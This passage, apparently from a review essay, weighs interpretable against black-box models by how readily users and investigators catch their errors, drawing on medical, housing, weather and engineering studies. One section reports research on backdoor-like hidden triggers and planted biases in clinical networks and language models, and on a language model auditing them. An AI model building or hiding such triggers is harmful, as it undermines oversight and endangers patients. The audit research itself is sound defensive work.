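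These results don't contradict the stroke study, because the auditor's task is different. The stroke models have named inputs, so an auditor can change one in a query and keep the rest fixed. A tag or a blur on an X-ray isn't a named input, so an auditor has to suspect it before trying to remove it.

Newer methods try to find possible shortcuts automatically. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* describes a method that ranks tens of thousands of words by how strongly the matching visual concept influences a model. In a test with planted cues, it identified the direction of a misleading cue's effect 92% of the time, versus 18% for a method that only compared images with the model's answers. The ranking uses the model's internal activations, so access to them did help here, at least relative to that other method. However, it failed for cues about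 position, such as left and right. The researchers measured the cues' true effects by changing the images and recording how the answers changed, which is again a test done by querying the model.

### Flaws that a network has learned

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in radiotherapy networks through the training data, which is closer to how real shortcuts arise. Their small networks decide whether a treatment-plan request can go to planning software or needs a physicist. Four written rules define the right answer. In one version, every training request that broke the rule about the jaw also broke another rule, so the network never learned the jaw rule. Other networks learned an outdated safety threshold, or a hidden trigger that made them ignore a missing organ outline only when the tumour target measured between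 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the networks' weights without any tools and found all 15 unlearned rules and shifted thresholds, but only one of the three triggers. With no access to the weights and at most 150 test requests per network, it found all five of the unlearned rules and shifted thresholds it was given. This took two to three minutes per network, much less time than reading the weights. It again found one of three triggers. Target volumes in the test ranged from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, so a request with a random volume would fall in the trigger's range only about once in 80 tries. An audit like the one on the stroke models could easily miss a flaw this narrow.

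As with the clean stroke models, it was hard to confirm that sound networks had no flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed only two of five without being pressed for an answer, and wrongly reported a flaw in another. The simplest test, comparing each network's decisions with the written rules on about 400,000 requests, worked best and separated every flawed network from every sound one in less than a second. Stroke models can't be checked this way because nobody can write down the correct risk for each patient.

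Claude Opus 5.5 also repaired all 16 of the flaws it had found by reading the weights, typically by changing 3 of a network's 433 parameters. A physicist could check a change that small. But some of the repairs used extremely large weights, and when Nusrat and Nusrat ran those networks in a common, less precise number format, most of them sent every request to the planning software, including the ones that needed a physicist. Retraining on correctly labelled requests also repaired the networks, but changed nearly every parameter.

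### Planted biases in language models

Planted-flaw tests are harder to interpret for language models, because the result depends on how the researchers plant the flaw. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of a language model to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. A second language model then tried to identify the bias. It did best on race and worst on age. Tools that expose a model's internals helped with race, but one of them worsened the results on age.

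When the auditor could only ask questions, its success closely followed how often the biased model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The training method affected how much the bias showed, even among models that gave biased answers reliably. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on training in 56 language models with planted behaviours. Their auditing agent did best with tools that only query the model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the benefits of tools in such tests carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

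## Whether people notice the errors of models they can read

The language model that found planted flaws in the stroke models could query them any number of times, which a doctor with one patient and one prediction cannot do. Failure legibility therefore depends on the reader, and the two most important kinds of reader are users and investigators. A user has to decide about one case, often within minutes, without knowing whether the model is wrong about it. An investigator, such as a developer, usually starts with a suspicion and many cases to compare, and can change the model. The researchers who noticed the asthma rule were investigators, but experiments give much less reason to think that a readable model helps users.

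### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. The first had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups used a linear regression with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Each regression's predictions were the same whether or not people saw its weights, so only the display could make them behave differently.

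Participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were odd, with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The regressions added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. On the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other people did, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting its price. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not. On the one with two bathrooms, the gap between people's estimates and the prediction was about the same whether or not they saw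 the weights, but those who saw them were further from the real price. The group without a model did worst on the ordinary apartments and best on the one with two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave almost the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The weights might have given people too much to take in, so they overlooked how strange the apartment was. People who could work out the model's prediction had also just written down a high number, and might have stayed close to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Seeing the weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes.

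The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less when they could see its weights, so the guessing step could not fully explain this effect. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and it no longer made a difference whether they could see the weights.

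This fits the idea of information overload, though the experiments did not measure what people looked at. One test apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula on the screen counted $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so it valued the bathrooms at $1,050,000 and the whole floor area at $350,000. That error is easy to find with a calculator, yet among people warned that the apartment was odd, those who could see the formula did no better than those who could not. Participants may not have tried very hard, since they received a flat payment regardless of accuracy. They were also laypeople pricing homes they would never buy.

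### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues tested clinicians in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they also saw a model's ratings, and 226 of the clinicians were given a heatmap of the chest X-ray as an explanation.

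Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had trained others to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were about 73% accurate, and the table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points. Three of the figures come from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and the last, for the biased model with explanations, comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

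| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Even with the heatmap, clinicians who saw a biased model did nine points worse than with no model. For patients over 80, the maps could give a clue to the bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to know what the map represented, recognise that the highlighted feature was irrelevant, and discount the model's rating.

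*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* uses this result to argue for checking a model's outputs instead of explaining them. The trial is weaker evidence against glass-box models, because its models were black boxes with post-hoc explanations. A curve that jumps at age 80 would be a much clearer clue than a patch of bone. But the faulty bathroom weight was also clear, and seeing it did not help people correct the price.

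### Following good predictions and overruling bad ones

Heatmaps have helped in other settings. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with Siemens factory workers, who looked for defects in photographs of electronic products, and 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Everyone saw a black-box model's score, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. The heatmap improved accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, for different reasons.

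| | Correct predictions followed, score only | With heatmap | Wrong predictions overruled, score only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% | 98.6% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists | 72.4% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers caught more of the model's errors. The radiologists caught fewer, and gained only because they stopped overruling so many correct predictions. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If it is right in a share *p* of cases and the radiologists' habits stay the same, the heatmap changes their overall accuracy by

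9.7*p* − 6.9(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is positive when *p* is above about 42%, so the heatmap helps with any decent model. It does harm at a hospital where the model has broken down, which is where a safety case would most need it to help. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), supporters have praised such explanations because they could promote appropriate reliance on black-box systems. With the heatmap, the radiologists relied on the model more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

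The factory workers saw a picture of a faultless product next to each product they checked, which could explain the difference. When the heatmap pointed to a component, they could compare it with the same component in the picture. Radiologists have no picture of the same patient without the lesion.

Other studies of doctors are mixed or discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. An explanation can also lead experts to reject a correct prediction. In one case from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the model correctly called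 a lesion malignant. Seven of eight radiologists thought it had focused on the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their benign diagnosis. The developers chose this case as an example of disagreement, so it does not show how often this happens.

The measured rate at which people accept wrong AI answers depends on who decides what counts as an error. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared the original labels of 50 medical images with the judgement of a separate panel of radiologists. Measured against the original labels, people accepted wrong AI answers in 15.6% of cases. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images lowered the rate to 11.4%. Some apparent blind trust is therefore reasonable disagreement about hard images.

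### Readable models against hidden ones since 2025

Few experiments have shown one group a glass-box model and another group the same model with its workings hidden. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 280 people predicted how many bicycles a city would rent out in a given hour. The model was additive, like the pneumonia model. Participants who saw its curves chose to use it slightly more often and had slightly smaller errors than those who didn't, but neither difference was statistically significant. Being allowed to adjust the predictions had a clearer effect on whether people used the model. Because the model was a good one, the experiment tested trust more than the ability to find errors.

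Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, trained an additive model of bicycle demand on too little data. This raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to about 130 and gave it some implausible curves, such as one showing higher demand in strong winds. They told 42 people that the model was imperfect and let them study its curves over sixteen practice predictions, with feedback on each. On new cases, the participants' average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model.

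The participants then answered eight questions that come close to measuring localisation. Each asked them to pick, from six options, the range of an input where the model was most wrong. They were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, even though they had been warned and had practised with the curves in front of them. The improvement in their predictions may be due more to common sense and feedback than to the curves, because most people know that strong wind discourages cycling. The study had no comparison group without the curves. An AI assistant that answered questions about the model helped no more than a page of written guidance.

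The evidence is somewhat better for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named findings and let users change them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), laypeople changed the named concepts more often when the model was inaccurate, and experts used about half of their changes to correct errors. People may do better with named concepts than with a weight or a curve because they can check a concept against the image, as the factory workers could check a component against the reference picture. A weight or a curve describes the model, and users have to relate it to the case at hand. Even with named concepts, experts disagree about what is in the image. The eight radiologists in the ultrasound study did not all make the same corrections to the lesion descriptions that the model had used. The number of corrections is evidence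 that people noticed errors, but not that their final decisions were better.

### What structure gives an investigator

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their own model, saw that its weight on bathrooms was unreasonably large, and designed the odd apartments to exploit the weakness. They add that this would have been harder with a black box, but it would not have been much harder, because anyone who raised the number of bathrooms by one would have seen the predicted price jump by $350,000.

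*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that researchers built to predict deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables. Closer inspection showed that one of the strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The correlation was real in the records, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. A doctor who sees only a patient's risk score has no reason to suspect this, while an investigator who goes through the inputs would easily notice it. The article also says that engineers look at a model's inner workings to debug it, while clinicians care whether its output is clinically relevant.

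Investigators misread models too. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* describes a study they ran with Harmanpreet Kaur and others, in which data scientists used two tools, the plots of additive models and SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The participants liked the tools but often trusted them too much and misused them, and few could describe the plots accurately.

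A model can also mislead people who read it correctly. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes three additive models that were trained on the same records of reoffending and were about equally accurate, but whose curves showed very different patterns. An investigator with only one of them could blame the data for a quirk of the fitting method, or see a sensible curve and stop looking. Fitting a second model in a different way is an easy check.

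On this evidence, structure helps investigators more than users. But the evidence for investigators is mainly individual discoveries, such as the asthma rule and the priest's visit, while the evidence on users comes from controlled experiments. A fair test would give developers a glass-box and a black-box model that had learned the same flaw, then measure how many found it and how long they took. Senoner and colleagues timed only how long their experts took to judge each image (about 5 seconds in the factory and 11 in radiology). None of these experiments included weather forecasters or fire analysts, who see how yesterday's prediction turned out and might learn a model's typical errors in a way that participants in a one-hour study cannot.

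### Better displays and training

Supporters of readable models can reply that the experiments tested poor displays. They have a point, since a one-line warning removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases automatically, having people make their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. However, the first two measures work just as well with a black box. For example, software can flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms using only the training data.

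The wording of advice can also affect whether people follow a model's errors. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople chose between sending medical help and sending the police to people in a mental health crisis. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of biased advice came as a descriptive flag with no recommendation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI.

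In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic measure, hiding doubtful predictions, on 259 clinicians. On the diagnoses that the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong prediction, and 55% when the software hid it and told them that the model was leaving the decision to them. With the prediction hidden, they also failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. For this illness, too little treatment may be more dangerous than too much. The test also favored the method, because the researchers used the true diagnoses, which a hospital would not know, to decide which predictions to hide.

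The same study contains the best hint that training could help. Among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by nine points, and hiding those predictions restored all nine. Among those who had not, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by twelve points, and hiding them restored only three. But the researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so experience with the software may not be what protected them.

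## Weighing diagnosability against accuracy

Few researchers have measured how much a readable model helps people trace its errors, but hospitals and engineering firms still have to choose models, and sometimes they must decide whether easier diagnosis is worth a few extra errors. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated this mainly in relation to medicine.

### Rudin's case for readable models

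*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a readable model often need not be less accurate. When the data are properly prepared and consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, complex and simple methods tend to perform about equally well. The pneumonia models fit this claim, with scores within 0.015 of one another.

Rudin's best example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were small and readable. If this is typical, comparisons on a fixed dataset undervalue readable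 models because they leave out the repairs that readability makes possible. But this is one project, and Rudin gives no figure for the improvement.

A small model also has fewer inputs that can be wrong. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from a Florida county. With three inputs and the same error rate, only about 3% of cases would contain a mistake.

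Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule doesn't cover the harder case, in which the interpretable model is slightly worse. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, so that buyers would at least know the difference in accuracy.

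Some of Rudin's own methods put a price on that gap. They search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

When *λ* is 0.01, the method keeps a rule only if the rule prevents at least ten errors per 1,000 training cases. The developer chooses *λ*, and the formula counts every error equally, whether or not anyone would notice it.

This position is harder to defend for images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, largely sympathises with Rudin but thinks regression models and decision trees are unlikely to replace the best networks for reading medical images. Grote is more hopeful about networks with readable parts. One of these, which Rudin helped to develop, compares a breast lesion with typical examples it has learned. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that its developers had not shown how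 it compared with an unrestricted network. Weather forecasting also has a real accuracy gap, with neural models forecasting everyday weather better than physics-based ones.

Rudin also overstates how readily people would notice a model's flaws. An X-ray network had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Rudin claims this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explanation of a black box. In the tests with planted hospital tags, however, heatmaps did not reliably reveal this kind of flaw.

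### The case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London defends the opposite position, which *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) describes and then disputes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London argues that patients need treatments that work, so a less accurate model endangers them unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that makes up for it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". His argument still allows a simpler model whose errors are easier to catch, if someone shows that this benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

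Woods (2022), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, repeats a thought experiment by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in which a patient chooses between a black-box machine surgeon with a cure rate of 90% and a human surgeon with a cure rate of 80%. Refusing the machine is hard to justify at those rates. A cure rate already includes the effects of every error, caught or uncaught, but hospitals usually know only a model's score on past cases. Two models with the same score can do different amounts of harm, depending partly on whether their errors are caught.

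Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, propose that doctors can trust a black box if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether results depend on quirks of the model
- a record of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

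Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with another algorithm only moves the problem, because somebody then has to justify trusting the explanation. This is a good argument against heatmaps, and Rudin makes a similar one, but it is much weaker against a glass-box model, which needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma are unclear about how much transparency they require. They present their account as not needing transparency, but later call it necessary, though insufficient, for establishing reliability.

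Even a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. In one example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both could defend their choice with the same data.

Grote's main objection to London is that evidence about a model transfers less well than evidence about a drug. Drug trial results often hold elsewhere if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. One network for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images impossible to grade.

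Supporters of testing can answer that hospitals should keep testing a model everywhere they use it. This is practical when the outcome is known soon, as with tomorrow's temperature, but much less so for a bridge or a once-in-a-century storm. Local tests would have caught the COVID-19 detectors' shortcut, but not the asthma error.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but more interpretable model could lead to better health. Patients benefit from a prediction only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore a system they do not understand. They support the steps of this argument with research on how people respond to algorithms, but cite no trial in which the less accurate model produced healthier patients. The experiment on bicycle rentals also gives little support to the idea that readability makes people more willing to use a model.

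Grote accepts that the trade-off is partly a matter of values. Some people will prefer a model that performs very well in certain conditions and fails badly in others, and some will prefer one that is steadier and better understood. Grote chooses the steadier one for medicine. That choice assumes that interpretable models are steadier, which the mammogram study in another set of hospitals did not show.

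Both sides distrust post-hoc explanations and think accuracy matters. Much of their disagreement is about how many dangerous errors people can catch by testing a model from outside, and how many more they would catch if they could read its internal workings.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that a black box makes 20 errors per 1,000 cases and the staff catch 40% of them in time. A structured model makes 30 errors, but the staff catch 80%. An error costs 10 units if someone catches it and 100 if nobody does. For *N* errors and a catch rate *d*, the loss is

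loss = *N* × (10*d* + 100(1 − *d*))

The table also shows what happens if the staff add an outside monitor that catches half of the errors they would have missed.

| Model | Errors | Caught | Uncaught | Loss per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 20 | 8 | 12 | 1,280 |
| Structured model | 30 | 24 | 6 | 840 |
| Black box with monitor | 20 | 14 | 6 | 740 |
| Structured model with monitor | 30 | 27 | 3 | 570 |

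Without a monitor, the structured model causes a third less loss than the black box, even though it makes 50% more errors. The two would cause equal loss if staff caught about 64% of the structured model's errors. If they caught 80%, the structured model could make up to 45 errors per 1,000 cases and still be the better choice.

The monitor raises the black box's catch rate to 70% and makes it better than the unmonitored structured model. Such comparisons can be unfair because the structured model could have a monitor too. With the same monitor on both, the structured model is better again. The black box would stay better only if the monitor worked better on it, or if the structured model were already so easy to check that a monitor added little. Monitors also raise false alarms. If each one counts as a loss of 1 unit, 100 false alarms per 1,000 cases would cancel the monitored black box's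 advantage over the unmonitored structured model.

The ranking of the unmonitored models depends on how much catching an error helps. If a missed error does *r* times as much harm as a caught one, the structured model is better when *r* is above about 2.7. In some uses *r* will be lower. A fire crew gains little from learning that a forecast was wrong after the road has closed, and at *r* = 1 only the number of errors matters.

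The catch rates are the least certain numbers here. If readability doesn't help staff at all and they catch 40% of either model's errors, the structured model's loss is 1,920 and the black box is clearly better. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the formula were no better than others at correcting its errors, and sometimes worse. An organisation could estimate its own catch rates by planting errors in past cases and counting how many the staff find, though few seem to have done so.

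An average loss can also hide rare, severe errors. If one uncaught error in a thousand causes a loss of 100,000 units instead of 100, those rare errors account for about half of the loss from uncaught errors, but a test of ordinary size will contain too few of them to estimate their rate.

### Faults that repeat until someone repairs them

The calculation so far treats every error as a separate event. A faulty thermometer or a wrong curve causes the same error again and again until somebody repairs it, so the time to repair matters as well. Suppose that a new fault adds *q* errors per 1,000 cases and lasts for *T* thousand cases. Over *n* thousand cases, the total is

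total loss = (10*d* + 100(1 − *d*)) × (*nN* + *qT*)

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and a fault adds 5 errors per 1,000. Without the fault, the total loss would be 8,400 for the structured model, which has no monitor, and 7,400 for the black box, which has one. With the fault, the staff repair the structured model after 1,000 cases, and its total loss is 8,540. They need 8,000 cases to repair the black box, and its total is 8,880. The slow repair gives the black box the higher loss, as would any repair that takes more than about 6,200 cases.

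Repair time depends on more than the class of model. The X-ray network that missed fluid in patients' lungs at Stanford needed only a new threshold. When ECMWF's new starting analyses made some neural forecasts worse, the centre retrained its own network but could not retrain the outside ones. FARSITE's failure to simulate the burning of Lahaina was easy to explain but had no quick repair. A buyer might therefore learn more about *T* by asking who can change the model, and how soon, than by asking whether it is a neural network.

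### What standards and regulators ask for

Engineers have long considered how hard a failure is to detect when they assess risk. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. Traditionally, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. A failure rated 9, 3 and 6 scores 162. An equally severe failure that is more frequent but easy to detect might be rated 9, 4 and 2, which gives 72, so the engineers would deal with it later.

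Like the loss calculation, the method gives credit for detection, but its ratings only show order, so a failure rated 6 isn't necessarily three times as hard to detect as one rated 2. Multiplying the ratings can also put a trivial failure above a fatal one. A fatal failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while a paint scratch rated 2, 5 and 5 scores 50. The method doesn't rate repair time.

According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), safety standards require components to be interpretable, traceable, highly accurate and robust, and machine-learning components fall short. The best image classifier the report cites is wrong 3% of the time on a standard test. A common target for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion, so the classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high. Cutting its errors from 30 to 20 per 1,000 would still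 leave the rate at 20 million times the target. The National Academies expect designers to close the gap by adding other parts, such as fault detectors, or radar that still works when a camera fails.

Outside safeguards can make up for a black box's unreadability, but they have weaknesses of their own. The National Academies want every learned component to have a detector that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Designers can test such a detector only on unusual inputs they have thought of, and they can't check before deployment whether real surprises will resemble those. A network also tends to learn only the distinctions its training task requires, so its detector may miss a difference that didn't matter in training.

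The report calls for diagnosability that does not require a glass-box model. Engineers should be able to trace an error to the training data responsible, or to use of the system outside its design conditions. For image networks, the report recommends both explanations and tests that alter irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background. It compares explanations to debugging tools, which are useful but labour-intensive. The National Academies also find a gap in both the science and the practice of trading accuracy against qualities such as transparency and robustness, so engineers have no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

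Aviation is the strictest of the fields considered here. Under the software standard DO-178C, engineers must link the code to written requirements. A trained network is hard to fit into this scheme because, as the National Academies point out, its specification is a set of training examples.

Medical device regulation is closer to London's view. According to Grote, the US Food and Drug Administration treats machine-learning models as medical devices, similar to ultrasound and X-ray machines, and evaluates them by the same process. A manufacturer can therefore get approval for a black-box model.

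The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and taking effect in stages, puts more weight on understanding. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override or stop it. Neither article bans black-box models. The duties mostly concern detecting problems and being able to intervene, so a hospital could meet them without being able to say which part of a model had caused an error.

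### Running two models side by side

Organisations do not always have to choose between a diagnosable model and a more accurate one. ECMWF runs its physics-based and neural forecasting systems together, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare many models before issuing a forecast. A second model can act as the outside monitor in the calculation above.

Suppose a neural model makes 20 errors per 1,000 forecasts and a physics-based model makes 30. In ten cases, both are wrong in the same way because they started from the same faulty estimate of the atmosphere. The neural model is wrong alone in ten cases and the physics-based model in 20, so the two disagree 30 times. If the office normally issues the neural forecast, comparing the two forecasts exposes ten of the neural model's 20 errors. If the staff catch 40% of the other ten, as before, they catch 14 of the 20 in all,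 which is the 70% in the table.

That result assumes that the staff can work out which model is wrong, which they can't do from the disagreement alone. In this example, a forecaster who always switched to the physics-based model would be wrong in 20 of the 30 cases, while one who always kept the neural forecast would gain nothing from the comparison. Checking also takes time, including in the 20 cases where the neural model was right. If each check costs more than 5 units, the monitored black box loses its advantage over the structured model alone.

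Forecasters can do better if they know how each model tends to fail. When HRES forecasts a record wind and GraphCast does not, the GraphCast forecast is weak evidence against the record, because GraphCast missed 91% of the wind records in Biegert and colleagues' test. But 62% of HRES's forecasts of record wind were false alarms, so the forecaster should probably treat the record as a serious possibility, somewhere near one in three, and look for other evidence. Neural models have been better at forecasting the paths of hurricanes, so there the forecaster would have good reason to favor them.

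A disagreement between models can also help locate an error. If forecasters rerun both models from a different starting analysis and the two forecasts converge, the starting state is a likely cause. If only one forecast changes much, that model is more sensitive to the starting state, which suggests where to look for the error. Such reruns take little compute with neural models. ECMWF learned from this sort of comparison which of its neural models had depended on the old analyses.

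Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. Most neural weather models depend on physics-based systems for their training data and starting analyses, so the two kinds of model can share a mistake. On Maui, FARSITE and the neural networks all used wind data too coarse to show the windstorm over Lahaina, so agreement between them would have meant little. Radar is a better check on a camera because fog affects the two differently. Similarly, a second model is most useful when its inputs and training data come from different sources than the first model's.

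Engineers often run two models in sequence, using a fast surrogate to discard most designs and a conventional solver to check the rest. This catches bad designs that the surrogate rated highly, but misses good designs that it wrongly discarded. If the engineers also run the solver on a random sample of the rejects, they can find some of those designs and estimate how often the surrogate is wrong across the whole range of designs.

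In medicine there is rarely an equation to check a neural network against, so the second model usually learns from the same records as the first. An additive model and a neural network trained on the pneumonia data would probably both have rated asthma patients as low risk. A hospital that compared only their predictions would have seen them agree. To find out that both were wrong, it would have had to look at the additive model's asthma curve or ask a doctor.
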